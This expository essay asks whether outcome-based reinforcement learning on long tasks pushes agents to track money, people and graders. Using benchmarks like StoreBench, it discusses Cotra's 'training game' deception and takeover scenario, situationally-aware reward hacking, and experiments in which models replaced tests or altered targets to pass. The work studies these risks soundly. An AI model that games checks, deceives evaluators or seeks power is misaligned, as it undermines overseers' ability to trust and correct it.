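# How outcome-based reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards modeling resources and overseers

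## The argument and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make better-scoring actions more likely. In the outcome-based form, the score depends only on how the task turned out. Some AI safety researchers argue that, on long tasks in realistic settings, this favors systems that keep track of whatever the result depends on, including money, access, the people whose cooperation the task requires, and the people or programs that judge the work. The evidence is much stronger for some steps of this argument than for others.

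An agent might, for example, run an online clothes shop for 60 simulated days. It can read the order book, the stock list, the suppliers' quotes and the bank balance, and it can reprice, restock, ship and refund. After day 60 a script calculates the profit, which becomes the agent's reward. The agent's *policy* is the function that turns everything it has seen so far into probabilities over its next actions. Here that function is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. One complete run of the shop, from opening day to the final tally, is an *episode*. The reward is an *outcome reward* because it depends on the profit, not on the steps that led to it. If a reviewer instead scored each purchase order as it went out, without waiting to see whether the stock sold, the agent would receive a *process reward*. The *grader*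 is whoever or whatever sets the reward, which is a script in this shop but can be a person or another model in other tasks. Before this training began, the network learned to predict text in a stage called *pretraining*, so it had already learned much of what people have written about shops, suppliers and AI training.

Researchers have built versions of this shop. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), an agent uses 29 tools to run an apparel store, built on working commerce software, for 30 to 365 simulated days. Growth in the store's net assets makes up 70 percent of the score, and the rest comes from reliable service and from attending every working period. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sets every intermediate reward to zero. Its agent is scored only on what the shop holds after 365 days in cash, deposit, money in transit and money owed to it. The agent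 never observes customer demand or supplier risk directly, so its policy has to rely on the history of what it has observed.

StoreBench also gives a score after every working period, and these scores add up exactly to the final growth in net assets. A policy that maximizes their sum also maximizes that growth, so scoring each period changes when the feedback arrives but not what it rewards. A reviewer's verdict on a purchase order is different, because the reviewer can disapprove of an order that would have made money.

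### Strategic awareness

This training supposedly produces *strategic awareness*, a term Carlsmith (2021) defines in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. An agent that makes plans has strategic awareness if the models of the world it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings. By power he means, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. His two test questions are what would happen if the system had access to more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware system has models that would let it answer both about as well as people can.

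The system must be able to answer questions using its models of the world, and it must also use those models to make its plans. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request qualifies only if it chooses what to write because the choice serves some objective of its own. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does not qualify because, although it plans, it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith does not require any particular algorithm. A single network with no separate planning part could meet the definition if it does something close enough to planning with a model that the same predictions about its behavior hold.

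The gap between having a model and planning with it shows up in ordinary business tasks. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put language models in charge of buying for a simulated produce wholesaler over 90 days and graded them once, after the last day. In some runs, customers who received short deliveries ordered less in the following weeks. In 69 of 323 such runs, across nine frontier models, the model linked the falling orders to its own earlier shortfalls in writing. It also extended protection against shortfalls to all six customer accounts within three mornings in only 12 of those 69. The 12 exclude models that had switched protection on at the start, and written notes are an incomplete record of what drives a model's choices. This knowledge is much simpler than anything in Carlsmith's definition, yet the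 models often failed to use it in their purchasing.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI systems that plan with strategic awareness. First, they would be useful. Jobs such as making a product profitable or winning a campaign seem to require this kind of understanding, and people will want to automate them. Second, the available techniques may produce such systems even for jobs that do not require them, if the most efficient way to automate many tasks is to train one broadly informed planner and then adapt it. Third, strategic awareness may arise as a byproduct of sophistication, in systems whose designers did not want it or notice it. Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and says he would be much reassured if these systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

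The argument about outcome rewards develops the byproduct reason and relies on usefulness for its force. Carlsmith connects the two, arguing that the more useful a form of cognition is for a task, the more one should expect it to appear in heavily optimized systems, whether or not anyone asked for it. He leaves the mechanism fairly open. Outcome-based reinforcement learning is a candidate because it selects for whatever helps earn the reward, even if the designer didn't intend it.

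### A model that plays the training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra described a hypothetical case of such training. A company called Magma trains one large network, Alex, to do research work at a computer. Alex first learns to predict what it will see next in text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person at the keyboard would do. It then goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with much of the reward based on human judgment. Alex might earn reward for winning games, for writing code that runs efficiently and looks well written to reviewers, or for giving business advice, which people score partly on how sensible it sounds and partly on the results when someone follows it.

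To keep the story simple, Cotra assumes that the company trains the most powerful model it can, that the training recipe scales up to models that can do frontier research on their own, and that safety work stops at basic measures against visible bad behavior. She calls this exact story very unlikely, but thinks its conclusion carries over to messier versions unless one of the three assumptions fails.

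Cotra expects Alex to develop extensive *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is, how its training works and who has power over it. Many of its training tasks involve working with people, and from their ratings it can learn what they look for, what they misunderstand and which biases they have. Magma would probably teach Alex that it is a machine learning model, since that makes for a better assistant. Magma also wants to automate machine learning research, so Alex has to understand how developers design reward signals and the web pages where evaluators enter their ratings. Alex can also pick up clues from what it reads. Cotra compares Alex to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays. She thinks censoring all the clues would remove much of the model's value.

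So far the argument has mostly been about how much evidence Alex has and how well it could draw conclusions from it. Reward matters once Alex acts on what it knows. Cotra uses *playing the training game* to mean making one's behavior look as desirable as possible to the researchers while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever it conflicts with reward. Such conflicts arise because evaluators make mistakes. An evaluator who is wrong about a fact will score a true answer below one that repeats the error. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s and marking it down for heliocentrism. Evaluators may also respond to charm, or notice gains in day-to-day efficiency more readily than a small added risk of a severe supply failure. In all these cases, a policy that models the evaluator can collect reward that a straightforwardly honest policy cannot.

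Better graders reduce the number of such cases, and Cotra expects ordinary fixes to remove most of the misbehavior that people can detect. But she argues that playing the training game still gets more reward overall than honesty as long as training includes any situations where the model could tell that deceit would increase its reward. If no such situations remain, the two strategies get equal reward.

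When Cotra writes that training "incentivizes" this strategy, she means only that it would earn more reward than the alternatives. She treats whether training would find it as a separate question. Some people have suggested to her that honesty might be a particularly simple or natural strategy for a network to learn, so that training would settle on it even at some loss of reward. She does not find the arguments compelling, and thinks it brittle to bet that training will be strong enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to find the strategy that earns more reward. A lot of her case depends on this judgment about what networks tend to learn.

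Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a version of the argument tied more closely to existing techniques, in which pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning on a reward function derived from human feedback. They define situational awareness as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge applies to the policy itself and its context, and using that knowledge to choose actions. They expect training to reward this skill because it improves ordinary performance. A policy gives answers with better-calibrated confidence if it can estimate what information it has, follows requests better if it can predict what people typically want from such systems, and chooses better courses of action if it can estimate its own abilities. The same skill also allows what they call situationally-aware reward hacking, in which a policy behaves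 as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in the feedback only where it predicts that supervisors will not notice. Penalties for misbehavior then give the policy information about which kinds supervisors catch.

### Five premises

Put together, this reasoning comes to five premises.

1. Training strengthens whatever computation inside the network raises reward, whether or not anyone intended it.
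2. The results of long real-world tasks depend on resources, access, other people and graders.
3. The best action varies with these things. A shop with $200 in the bank should order differently from one with $20,000.
4. So a policy that tracks them earns more than one that does not, and training favors it.
5. With enough varied tasks, this tracking becomes general strategic awareness.

Premise 1 is close to a description of the training algorithm, and the mathematics behind it is fairly straightforward, but it requires attempts with different scores. Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in their store. The untrained model almost never made a profit, and every loss scored zero on the business part of the grade, so training had no better attempts to reinforce. They had to extend the scale below zero so that a small loss scored higher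 than a large one.

In any particular task, it is easy to confirm that results depend on resources and people. The shop that Shi and colleagues built closes for good if fines use up its security deposit, and a better rating brings it more orders. The agent in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), told to finish a simulated year with as much money as possible, has to bargain suppliers down, and the benchmark scores its negotiating and its avoidance of fraud separately. Designers can partly control how far the result depends on quirks of the grader, although a human evaluator can't be patched the way code can. Raghuvanshi and colleagues searched 756 early trials and their own code for ways to inflate the score without running the store well, and closed each one they found. A scripted policy that tries every known exploit now averages 0.04, while scripts that trade honestly average between 0.46 and 0.76.

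Premise 3 requires more than dependence, because a result may depend on something that the best policy never needs to check if one habit works well enough in every case. In the wholesaler simulation, for example, one of the scripted buyers covers every customer against shortfalls from the first day, whether or not that quarter's customers would punish a short delivery. It earned an average of $10,795 a quarter, against $7,749 for the best language model. A planner with perfect knowledge of the future earned $16,923, so better-informed decisions could earn more than the scripted buyer did, though no real buyer could gain the full difference.

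This matters for premise 4 because training may also produce only the habit. Bansal and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by rewarding it whenever it finished a quarter with more profit than an earlier reference run. They then tested the trained and untrained models on a business new to the trained model, instructing both to protect all customers from the start. The trained model withdrew protection 1.0 times a quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained model. The two were about equally likely to recognize in their reasoning that empty shelves hide lost demand (85.6 percent of the time for the trained model and 84.7 percent for the untrained one). The profit gain, $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, could easily be noise. The trained model also kept protection on through calm quarters, when doing so cost money. The reward therefore seems to have made the model follow a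 rule more consistently, with no sign that it improved the model's understanding of the customers. However, training consisted of only four updates, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of a long run.

Premise 5 is the largest step in the argument. Cotra begins her support for it with pretraining. A model can handle one narrow kind of text by memorizing it, but memorizing won't give high accuracy across many kinds, so training on them favors deeper principles that carry over to new situations. She expects varied reinforcement learning to build on this in the same way. There is some small-scale evidence of transfer. Training Qwen3.5-27B on five tasks of 7 to 15 days in the StoreBench shop raised its average score on eleven unfamiliar tasks of 30 to 45 days from 0.136 to 0.373, and its share of profitable runs from 3 to 72 percent. Most of the gain came from shipping on time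 and handling returns. The trained model still did little repricing or restocking, and all sixteen tasks take place in the same store.

Besides warning against inferring what abilities a task requires, Carlsmith gives another reason for doubt here. There may not be economic demand for one system that does everything. A group of narrower systems could do a chief executive's planning, with one proposing plans, one predicting earnings, and one predicting whether a panel of people would call the plan legal and ethical. The group as a whole would still plan strategically, but none of its members would be a strategically aware planner. The pressure in premise 5 acts on a network that faces many kinds of task, so it would not act on a specialist that only forecasts earnings.

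### Wanting power is a further claim

None of the five premises includes a desire for power. The shop agent might represent that a larger credit line would let it stock up before a holiday, and apply for one because doing so raises profit. It would then be using strategic knowledge to earn the episode's reward. An aim that extends past day 60, or that sets the agent against the people who run it, would need another source.

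Carlsmith keeps the two apart. Strategic awareness belongs to his description of the systems that people might build. That such systems would have reason to gain and hold power, because power helps with most objectives, is a separate hypothesis, and it leads to trouble only if their objectives are also faulty. The numbers he attached show how much distance he saw between the two. In 2021 he put about 65 percent on it becoming feasible before 2070 to build highly capable planners with strategic awareness, and about 5 percent on the whole chain ending in existential catastrophe by then. (He later raised the second figure to above 10 percent.)

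Ngo and colleagues likewise treat misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate factors, each with its own argument. Cotra does argue that takeover would follow, but her argument also requires that large numbers of copies be at work in the real world and that people lose track of what they do. She does not regard a model that flatters its evaluators in the laboratory as a catastrophe in itself, and points out that students and employees do much the same. She worries about what the strategy behind the flattery would lead the model to do once nobody could check the results. By then, if the five premises hold, the model would already have the understanding of people and resources that it needs to try to take control.

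## How a reward at the end of a task changes what a network tracks

Most language-model agents that learn from outcomes do so through some version of the *policy gradient*, a rule that changes a network's weights to make actions followed by above-average reward more likely. One round of training goes like this:

1. Run the current policy on the task many times, recording every action.
2. Score each episode when it ends.
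3. Subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each episode's score.
4. Change the weights so that every action in an episode that beat the baseline becomes more likely, and every action in an episode that fell short becomes less likely, in proportion to the margin.

The next round starts from the changed policy. In symbols, the direction of the change is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (R-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

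Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ is the weights, $R$ is the episode's score, and $\bar R$ is the baseline. The policy gives probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ to action $a_t$ after seeing the history $h_t$. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction to move the weights to increase the quantity after it fastest. To evaluate the formula, we take the change in weights that would make each action more likely, multiply it by the episode's score minus the baseline, add up the results over the episode, and average over episodes.

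Lambert's derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows why such a simple rule is enough. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's weights. The trainer therefore needs no model of the customers or the reviewers, only a way to run episodes and score them. The formula also has no term for how the designer intended the policy to reach a high score, which is the basis of premise 1.

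Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because an equal push on every available action moves no probability. It does make individual updates less noisy. One standard method, proximal policy optimization or PPO, trains a second network called a *critic* to estimate how well an episode is likely to go from each point onward, and uses that estimate as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. In the version that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, the policy attempts the same task $G$ times, and attempt $i$ receives the *advantage*

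$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

which then takes the place of $R-\bar R$. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed, with success scoring 1 and failure 0. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's number. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. This is the problem that Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran into in their store.

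### An agent that can read its budget

Suppose an agent must build a sales forecast and first decides whether to buy a dataset or use a free one. Its budget is high or low with equal chance. If the budget is high, buying leads to success 90 percent of the time. If the budget is low, buying uses up money the agent needs later, and the agent succeeds 10 percent of the time. With the free dataset, it succeeds half the time on either budget.

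Always buying data earns 0.9 when the budget is high and 0.1 when it is low, which averages 0.5. Using free data also earns 0.5, so a policy without access to the budget averages 0.5 however it mixes the two. A policy with access to the budget can buy when it is high and use free data when it is low, which averages (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The *value of information* of a variable is how much the best achievable expected reward rises when the policy can condition on it, so for the budget it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

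Under the definition in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an agent has an incentive to observe something when the value of information, a quantity that goes back to work by Howard in 1966, is positive. *Agent Incentives* (2021) connects this to behavior by showing that if every optimal policy depends on a variable, taking that variable away lowers the best reward an agent can get. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, by Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), calculates how much an optimal policy reveals about its surroundings. These results all concern optimal policies. They don't describe how a network changes during training, which starts from a policy that isn't optimal.

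To see some of it, give the policy just two adjustable numbers. Let the log-odds of buying be $w_0 + w_1 b$, where $b$ is +1 for a high budget and −1 for a low one. Then $w_0$ is a general inclination to buy, and $w_1$ is how strongly the choice depends on the budget. Write $p_H$ and $p_L$ for the resulting probabilities of buying on a high and a low budget, and $d_H$ and $d_L$ for how much buying improves the chance of success over free data in each case. The policy gradient works out to

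$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_0} = \tfrac12\big[p_H(1-p_H)\,d_H + p_L(1-p_L)\,d_L\big]$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_1} = \tfrac12\big[p_H(1-p_H)\,d_H - p_L(1-p_L)\,d_L\big]$$

At the start $w_0 = w_1 = 0$, so the agent buys half the time on either budget and both $p(1-p)$ terms equal 0.25. Buying raises the expected reward by 0.4 on a high budget and lowers it by 0.4 on a low one. The gradient is therefore 0 on $w_0$ and 0.1 on $w_1$, so the first update changes only how much the agent's choice depends on the budget.

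With a baseline of 0.5, an episode in which the agent buys on a high budget and succeeds contributes +0.25 to both $w_0$ and $w_1$. An episode in which it buys on a low budget and fails contributes −0.25 to $w_0$ and +0.25 to $w_1$. Across the two episodes, the contributions to $w_0$, the general inclination to buy, cancel, while those to $w_1$, the dependence on the budget, add up to +0.5. On average, seven in ten episodes push $w_1$ up by 0.25. The other three push it down by the same amount, because bad choices sometimes work out and free data succeeds or fails by luck.

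If buying on a low budget succeeds 60 percent of the time instead of 10, buying is better than free data on either budget, so the best policy always buys and the value of information is 0. Premise 3, that the best action varies with the resource, no longer holds. Yet the initial gradient on $w_1$ is still positive, at 0.0375, compared with 0.0625 on $w_0$. Buying beats free data by 0.4 on a high budget but only 0.1 on a low one, so the policy learns to buy more quickly when the budget is high, and for a while its choices depend on the budget.

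If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the gap in behavior is widest when the agent buys about 87 percent of the time on a high budget and 65 percent on a low one. The gap then closes because the agent starts buying nearly always in both cases, and both $p(1-p)$ terms shrink toward zero. But $w_1$ peaks at about 0.82 and then falls slowly toward 0.69, rather than returning to zero. Once the agent nearly always buys, the remaining dependence on the budget reduces reward very little, so training does almost nothing to remove it.

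A test on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, could therefore find behavior that depends on a resource even though the finished policy has no use for the information. The dependence can also come back. If later training brought $w_0$ down to zero and left $w_1$ at 0.69, the agent would buy two times in three on a high budget and one time in three on a low one. A two-number policy is much simpler than a language model, and other parts of a real training setup may erase a leftover weight like $w_1$. But this example shows that training can push a policy to track a variable for a while even when the best policy gains nothing from tracking it.

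### One score for thousands of actions

The forecasting agent made one decision before it got its score. Typical agent episodes are much longer, at 10 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026). In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions caused the result. Basic GRPO does not attempt this. If a wrong tool call on turn 3 makes the task fail, GRPO gives the same penalty to that call and to the dozens of sensible actions after it.

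The basic rule still gets the average right, because an action that helps will appear somewhat more often in good episodes than in bad ones, but it can take very many episodes for the difference to show. Suppose the purchase in the first version of the forecasting task is part of a long project, so that it moves the chance of success by only one percentage point, up to 51 percent on a high budget and down to 49 percent on a low one. The value of information drops from 0.2 to 0.005 and the gradient on $w_1$ from 0.1 to 0.0025, both by a factor of forty. The noise does not drop, because each episode still moves $w_1$ by 0.25, now up in 505 episodes out of a thousand and down in 495. The average push is two standard errors above zero after about 20 episodes in the original task, but only after about 40,000 in this one.

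Training more strongly favors tracking a variable that affects many decisions, because each decision adds to the sum in the formula. The shop agent's cash balance, for example, matters to every order it places. Training does much less to make the network track a fact that matters once, such as one supplier's habit of delivering late in December.

Longer tasks also make the learning signal noisier. A correct action early in an episode can be followed by any number of mistakes, so its score varies widely between attempts. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that GRPO's baseline becomes less effective at reducing it. The baseline is an average over whole attempts, so it estimates the chance of success from the starting point. A good web search may raise that chance a lot, and a bad one may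 lower it a lot, but the baseline doesn't change. In the paper's search task, the gap between the baseline and the actual chance of success grew as the agent was allowed more turns. The paper also shows that in extreme cases such a baseline can make the updates noisier than having no baseline.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. They used GRPO to train a small open model on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. The model succeeded on 76.7 percent of the tasks that can be done in four steps or fewer, and on 53.5 percent of those that need more than seven. When it took the same action in the same situation in different attempts, the action sometimes received credit in one attempt and blame in another. At its peak, this happened to more than 40 percent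 of such actions.

That figure is less serious than it sounds, because even the one-decision budget task sends 30 percent of its updates the wrong way and is still easy to learn. Contradictory credit means that the network needs more episodes, and it prevents learning only when the training run is too short to average it out. However, "long" in this experiment means more than seven steps, which is less than a morning's work for the shop agent.

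### Methods that divide the credit

Zhang counts 69 papers on the problem between January 2024 and July 2026, most of which propose a new way to assign credit. Several recent ones compare actions that different attempts took from a similar position. Wang and colleagues cut each episode at milestones that the environment can detect, such as picking up the right object, and compare only attempts that reached the same milestone. Success on the long chores rose from 53.5 to 92.9 percent, and the share of attempts that contributed anything to learning rose from 23.7 to 82.0 percent. An earlier method, GiGPO, which looks for situations that recur across attempts, reached 79.5 percent on the long chores. Wang and colleagues' method did only slightly better on the short chores, at 96.8 percent, so most of GRPO's drop on long ones seems to come from how it assigns credit rather than from the chores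 being harder.

Exact repeats are rare in language tasks because a model can phrase the same request in many ways. Jiang and colleagues therefore group actions by meaning and compare what the agent does in general with what it did in successful episodes. They report less noise and steadier training. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines whole-episode and single-step credit and sets the mixture at each step by how unlikely the model's own response was. Its method had the highest average success of those compared on ALFWorld and an online shopping task, at two model sizes.

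PPO's critic should in principle solve the problem, since it estimates the agent's prospects at every step. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether it does. They stopped agents partway through an episode, sampled several possible next actions, and played each one out repeatedly to see which was better. The critic ranked pairs of actions fairly well for decisions near the end of the episode. For decisions far from the end, its ranking was close to chance, even though it could still predict returns to some degree. They then trained the critic to also predict whether the task would eventually succeed, and gave each action credit for raising or lowering that prediction. This improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points across five benchmarks. The gain is much smaller than the one from milestones, but the method doesn't require anyone to define them.

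A critic learns to predict the result of a task, so it benefits from representing anything that helps predict that result, even if the best action does not depend on it. In the version of the budget task where buying is always best, the policy has no lasting use for the budget. The critic still needs the budget to predict the result, because the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on a high budget and 60 percent on a low one. The critic is usually a separate copy of the network, so this knowledge does not end up in the policy, but some of it may if the two share weights.

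Reading transcripts afterwards can also reveal only so much about credit. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden fact fully determines the agent's action and the reward is always 1. The same record could come from a world where the action raises the expected reward or from one where it lowers it. No method that uses only the text, the action and the outcome can tell these worlds apart. To do that, one has to restore the earlier state and try a different action. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it samples actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on what the policy has seen, but this sampling makes its estimates noisy.

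### Behavior that training never samples

Better credit assignment cannot reinforce an action that no episode contains. If a plan takes four unusual moves and the policy makes each 10 percent of the time, the policy completes the plan about once in 10,000 attempts. Until it does, even a large payoff from the plan has no effect on the weights.

GRPO rewards rare successes heavily. If only one of sixteen attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of almost +3.9, compared with +1 for each success when half of them succeed. But PPO and GRPO also limit how far an action's probability can move in one round. With a limit of 20 percent, once an action's probability has risen from 1 percent to above 1.2 percent, its own success no longer pushes it higher in that round. Lambert points out that this limit can keep a model from learning rare but important tokens.

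Theoretical work on very small problems shows that a policy can also commit too early to an inferior action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that under some update rules, a policy has a positive chance of getting stuck on one inferior action and never trying the others again. The plain policy gradient, with probabilities computed in the usual way, reacts slowly enough to avoid this. The baseline also affects how quickly a policy commits. In a three-option problem in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), which used a more aggressive update rule, a low baseline made policies settle quickly, sometimes on an inferior option, because even mediocre results exceeded it. With a higher baseline, every run found the best option, although it could take longer. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) develops the idea that slowing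 commitment may be a more important effect of baselines than reducing noise. These guarantees hold in the limit of endless training, whereas real runs are finite.

Experiments on reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, test the exploration limit in practice. The experimenters know which unintended behavior earns reward, and can watch whether the model learns it during training. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has its own flawed checker that accepts it, and a secure checker shows whether the code really works. A model could, at least in principle, work out the flaw from hints in the problem descriptions.

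The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the setup in many ways. The models learned to hack "very slowly, if at all" unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and the secure checker's scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that gap overstates the hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

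Lack of ability doesn't seem to explain this. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited the checker in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in less than 5 percent. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's reluctance to use exploits is also why reinforcement learning worked so slowly on the Qwen family, although the fine-tuned models were not the ones it had trained with reinforcement learning.

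*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) varies how often a model tries the exploit while holding the reward fixed. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, and it can edit the files that contain the problem and the test. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and six got better at arithmetic. The researchers then trained those six on about 15,600 worked solutions by a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which happened to cheat. After this, most of the six learned to exploit the test within 100 steps of the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in more than 96 percent of cases, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

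The models also cheated in different ways. A 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the target number to one it could reach. The 7-billion-parameter model that had seen demonstrations replaced the test with one that always passes. Both exploits earned the same reward, and training reinforced the one each model had come across. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) builds on the same logic by telling models about the flaws, either in the prompt or through documents in earlier training, before testing whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking.

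Other models found shortcuts without such help. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, during early training and evaluation, models in coding environments looked up the official fix in a project's version history or copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder. This shows that the models tried these shortcuts, but not how much training increased their use. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes hacking in two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, after reinforcement learning on a large set of exploitable coding tasks. Capable programmers routinely look through a project's history, so a good coding agent will stumble on that shortcut early, but it is less likely to stumble on an exploit that requires a particular string in a comment.

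### What the algorithm does for premises 1 and 4

Training strengthens computation that contributed to actions in better-than-average episodes. Premise 1 overstates this by claiming that training strengthens whatever computation raises reward. A computation that would raise reward isn't strengthened for that reason if it has never affected an action. Training can also strengthen a computation that merely happened to be active in some lucky episodes, until enough other episodes cancel the effect. The second half of the premise, that the designers' intentions make no difference, holds up well, since the 3-billion-parameter model changed the target number even though nobody wanted it to.

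According to Premise 4, a policy that tracks resources and people gets more reward, and training favors it for that reason. The budget example simplified this by giving the policy the value of $b$, but a real agent has to work out its budget from invoices and bank statements. Suppose the log-odds of buying are $w_0 + w_1 c\,b$, where $c$ measures how closely some quantity inside the network follows the true budget. At the start of the first version of the task, the gradient on $w_1$ is $0.1c$ and the gradient on $c$ is $0.1w_1$. If the network neither has an estimate of the budget nor tends to use one, both gradients are zero. If it already has a perfect estimate ($c = 1$), the gradient on $w_1$ is 0.1. Real networks rarely start at exactly zero, but early progress can be very slow when both $c$ and $w_1$ are small. Outcome rewards should therefore connect a network's existing knowledge to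 its actions much more readily than they build that knowledge from nothing, although researchers dispute how much reinforcement learning can create.

On this account, premise 4 is most plausible for a risk like running out of cash. The agent can read its balance, the balance affects many decisions, and misjudging it ruins the episode. The premise is weaker for a reviewer's slight preference in tone, which may change the score by a point or less and take tens of thousands of episodes to learn, unless text the model has read already suggests it. It is weakest for a flaw in the grader that the agent has no reason to probe.

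All of these limits could change. A method that needs fewer episodes to find the purchase that decided the score should also need fewer to find the decisive piece of flattery, if flattery affected the score. Most of the failures to learn hacking come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. More capable models try more things, and they start training with better estimates of how a budget is likely to change and how a customer or grader is likely to respond.

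## When doing well requires a model of the world

The forecasting agent in the last section needed only one weight to make its purchases depend on its budget. Its policy did not predict where the money would go next or represent how to get more of it, so the agent fell far short of what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness.

Suppose a research agent sees "credits remaining: 3" at the top of its screen, and each database search normally uses one credit. The agent stops searching and starts to write. At least four things could explain this.

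1. *Accidental correlation.* The agent always starts writing after about twenty steps, and by then its credits are usually low. If an experimenter changes the 3 to 300 and leaves everything else alone, the agent still starts writing.
2. *A fixed rule.* The agent stops searching whenever the number is below five. Shown 300, it carries on. But it also stops at 3 on a day when searches are free.
3. *A forecast.* The agent expects the number to return to 50 every Monday. It spends its last three credits freely on Sunday evening and saves them on Tuesday.
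4. *A model of its own effects.* The agent predicts that one broad search will leave two credits, that three narrow ones will leave none, and that an email to the administrator might bring ten more. If the price of a broad search rises to three credits, it changes its plan without any further training.

A long enough list of fixed rules could imitate a forecast or a model of effects for every change the agent has seen before, so these tests are informative only when the change is new to the agent.

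Only forecasts and models of effects come close to strategic awareness. A forecast of Monday's refill doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition, which concerns what would follow from gaining or keeping power, because the forecast includes nothing the agent could do about its supply. An agent has a *world model* if it contains enough information to predict how its actions change its environment. A world model extends the model of effects from credits to everything else around the agent.

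### When the best policy has to respond

*Agent Incentives* shows how to check, from a causal diagram alone, whether an optimal policy can ignore a variable. A variable has a *response incentive* if some change to it would change the decision of every optimal policy. The agent doesn't have to see the variable directly. In the paper's example, a university's program predicts applicants' grades from the high school they attended. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grades, so the best predictions vary with race even though the program never sees it.

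Here is a diagram for an agent with a budget and a grader:

```
budget → bank statement → decision
budget → quality of the work → score
decision → quality of the work
grader's taste → past reviews → decision
grader's taste → score
```

The agent sees the bank statement and the grader's past reviews. To apply the criterion, we first delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that adds no information about the score, given the decision and the agent's other observations. If no path along the remaining arrows leads from a variable to the decision, at least one optimal policy ignores that variable.

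In this diagram, the first step removes neither observation. The bank statement reflects the budget, which affects the quality of the work, and the reviews reflect the grader's taste, which affects the score. Paths therefore run from both the budget and the grader's taste to the decision. If a script that measures only quality replaces the grader, the arrow from taste to score disappears. The reviews then carry no useful information, and an optimal policy can ignore the grader's taste even if the agent still sees the reviews. Hiding the reviews also removes the path from taste to the decision, although the agent would still gain from knowing the grader's taste. In practice, the designer would also have to hide every other trace of that taste, such as a style guide or the grader's name.

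A path in the diagram shows only that a response incentive is possible. In the version of the budget task where buying is best on either budget, the arrows are the same, but the best policy always buys. Likewise, a grader who takes ten points off everything affects the score but gives the agent no reason to behave differently. The diagram can rule out a response incentive, but you need the numbers to show that one exists, and more numbers to tell how strong it is.

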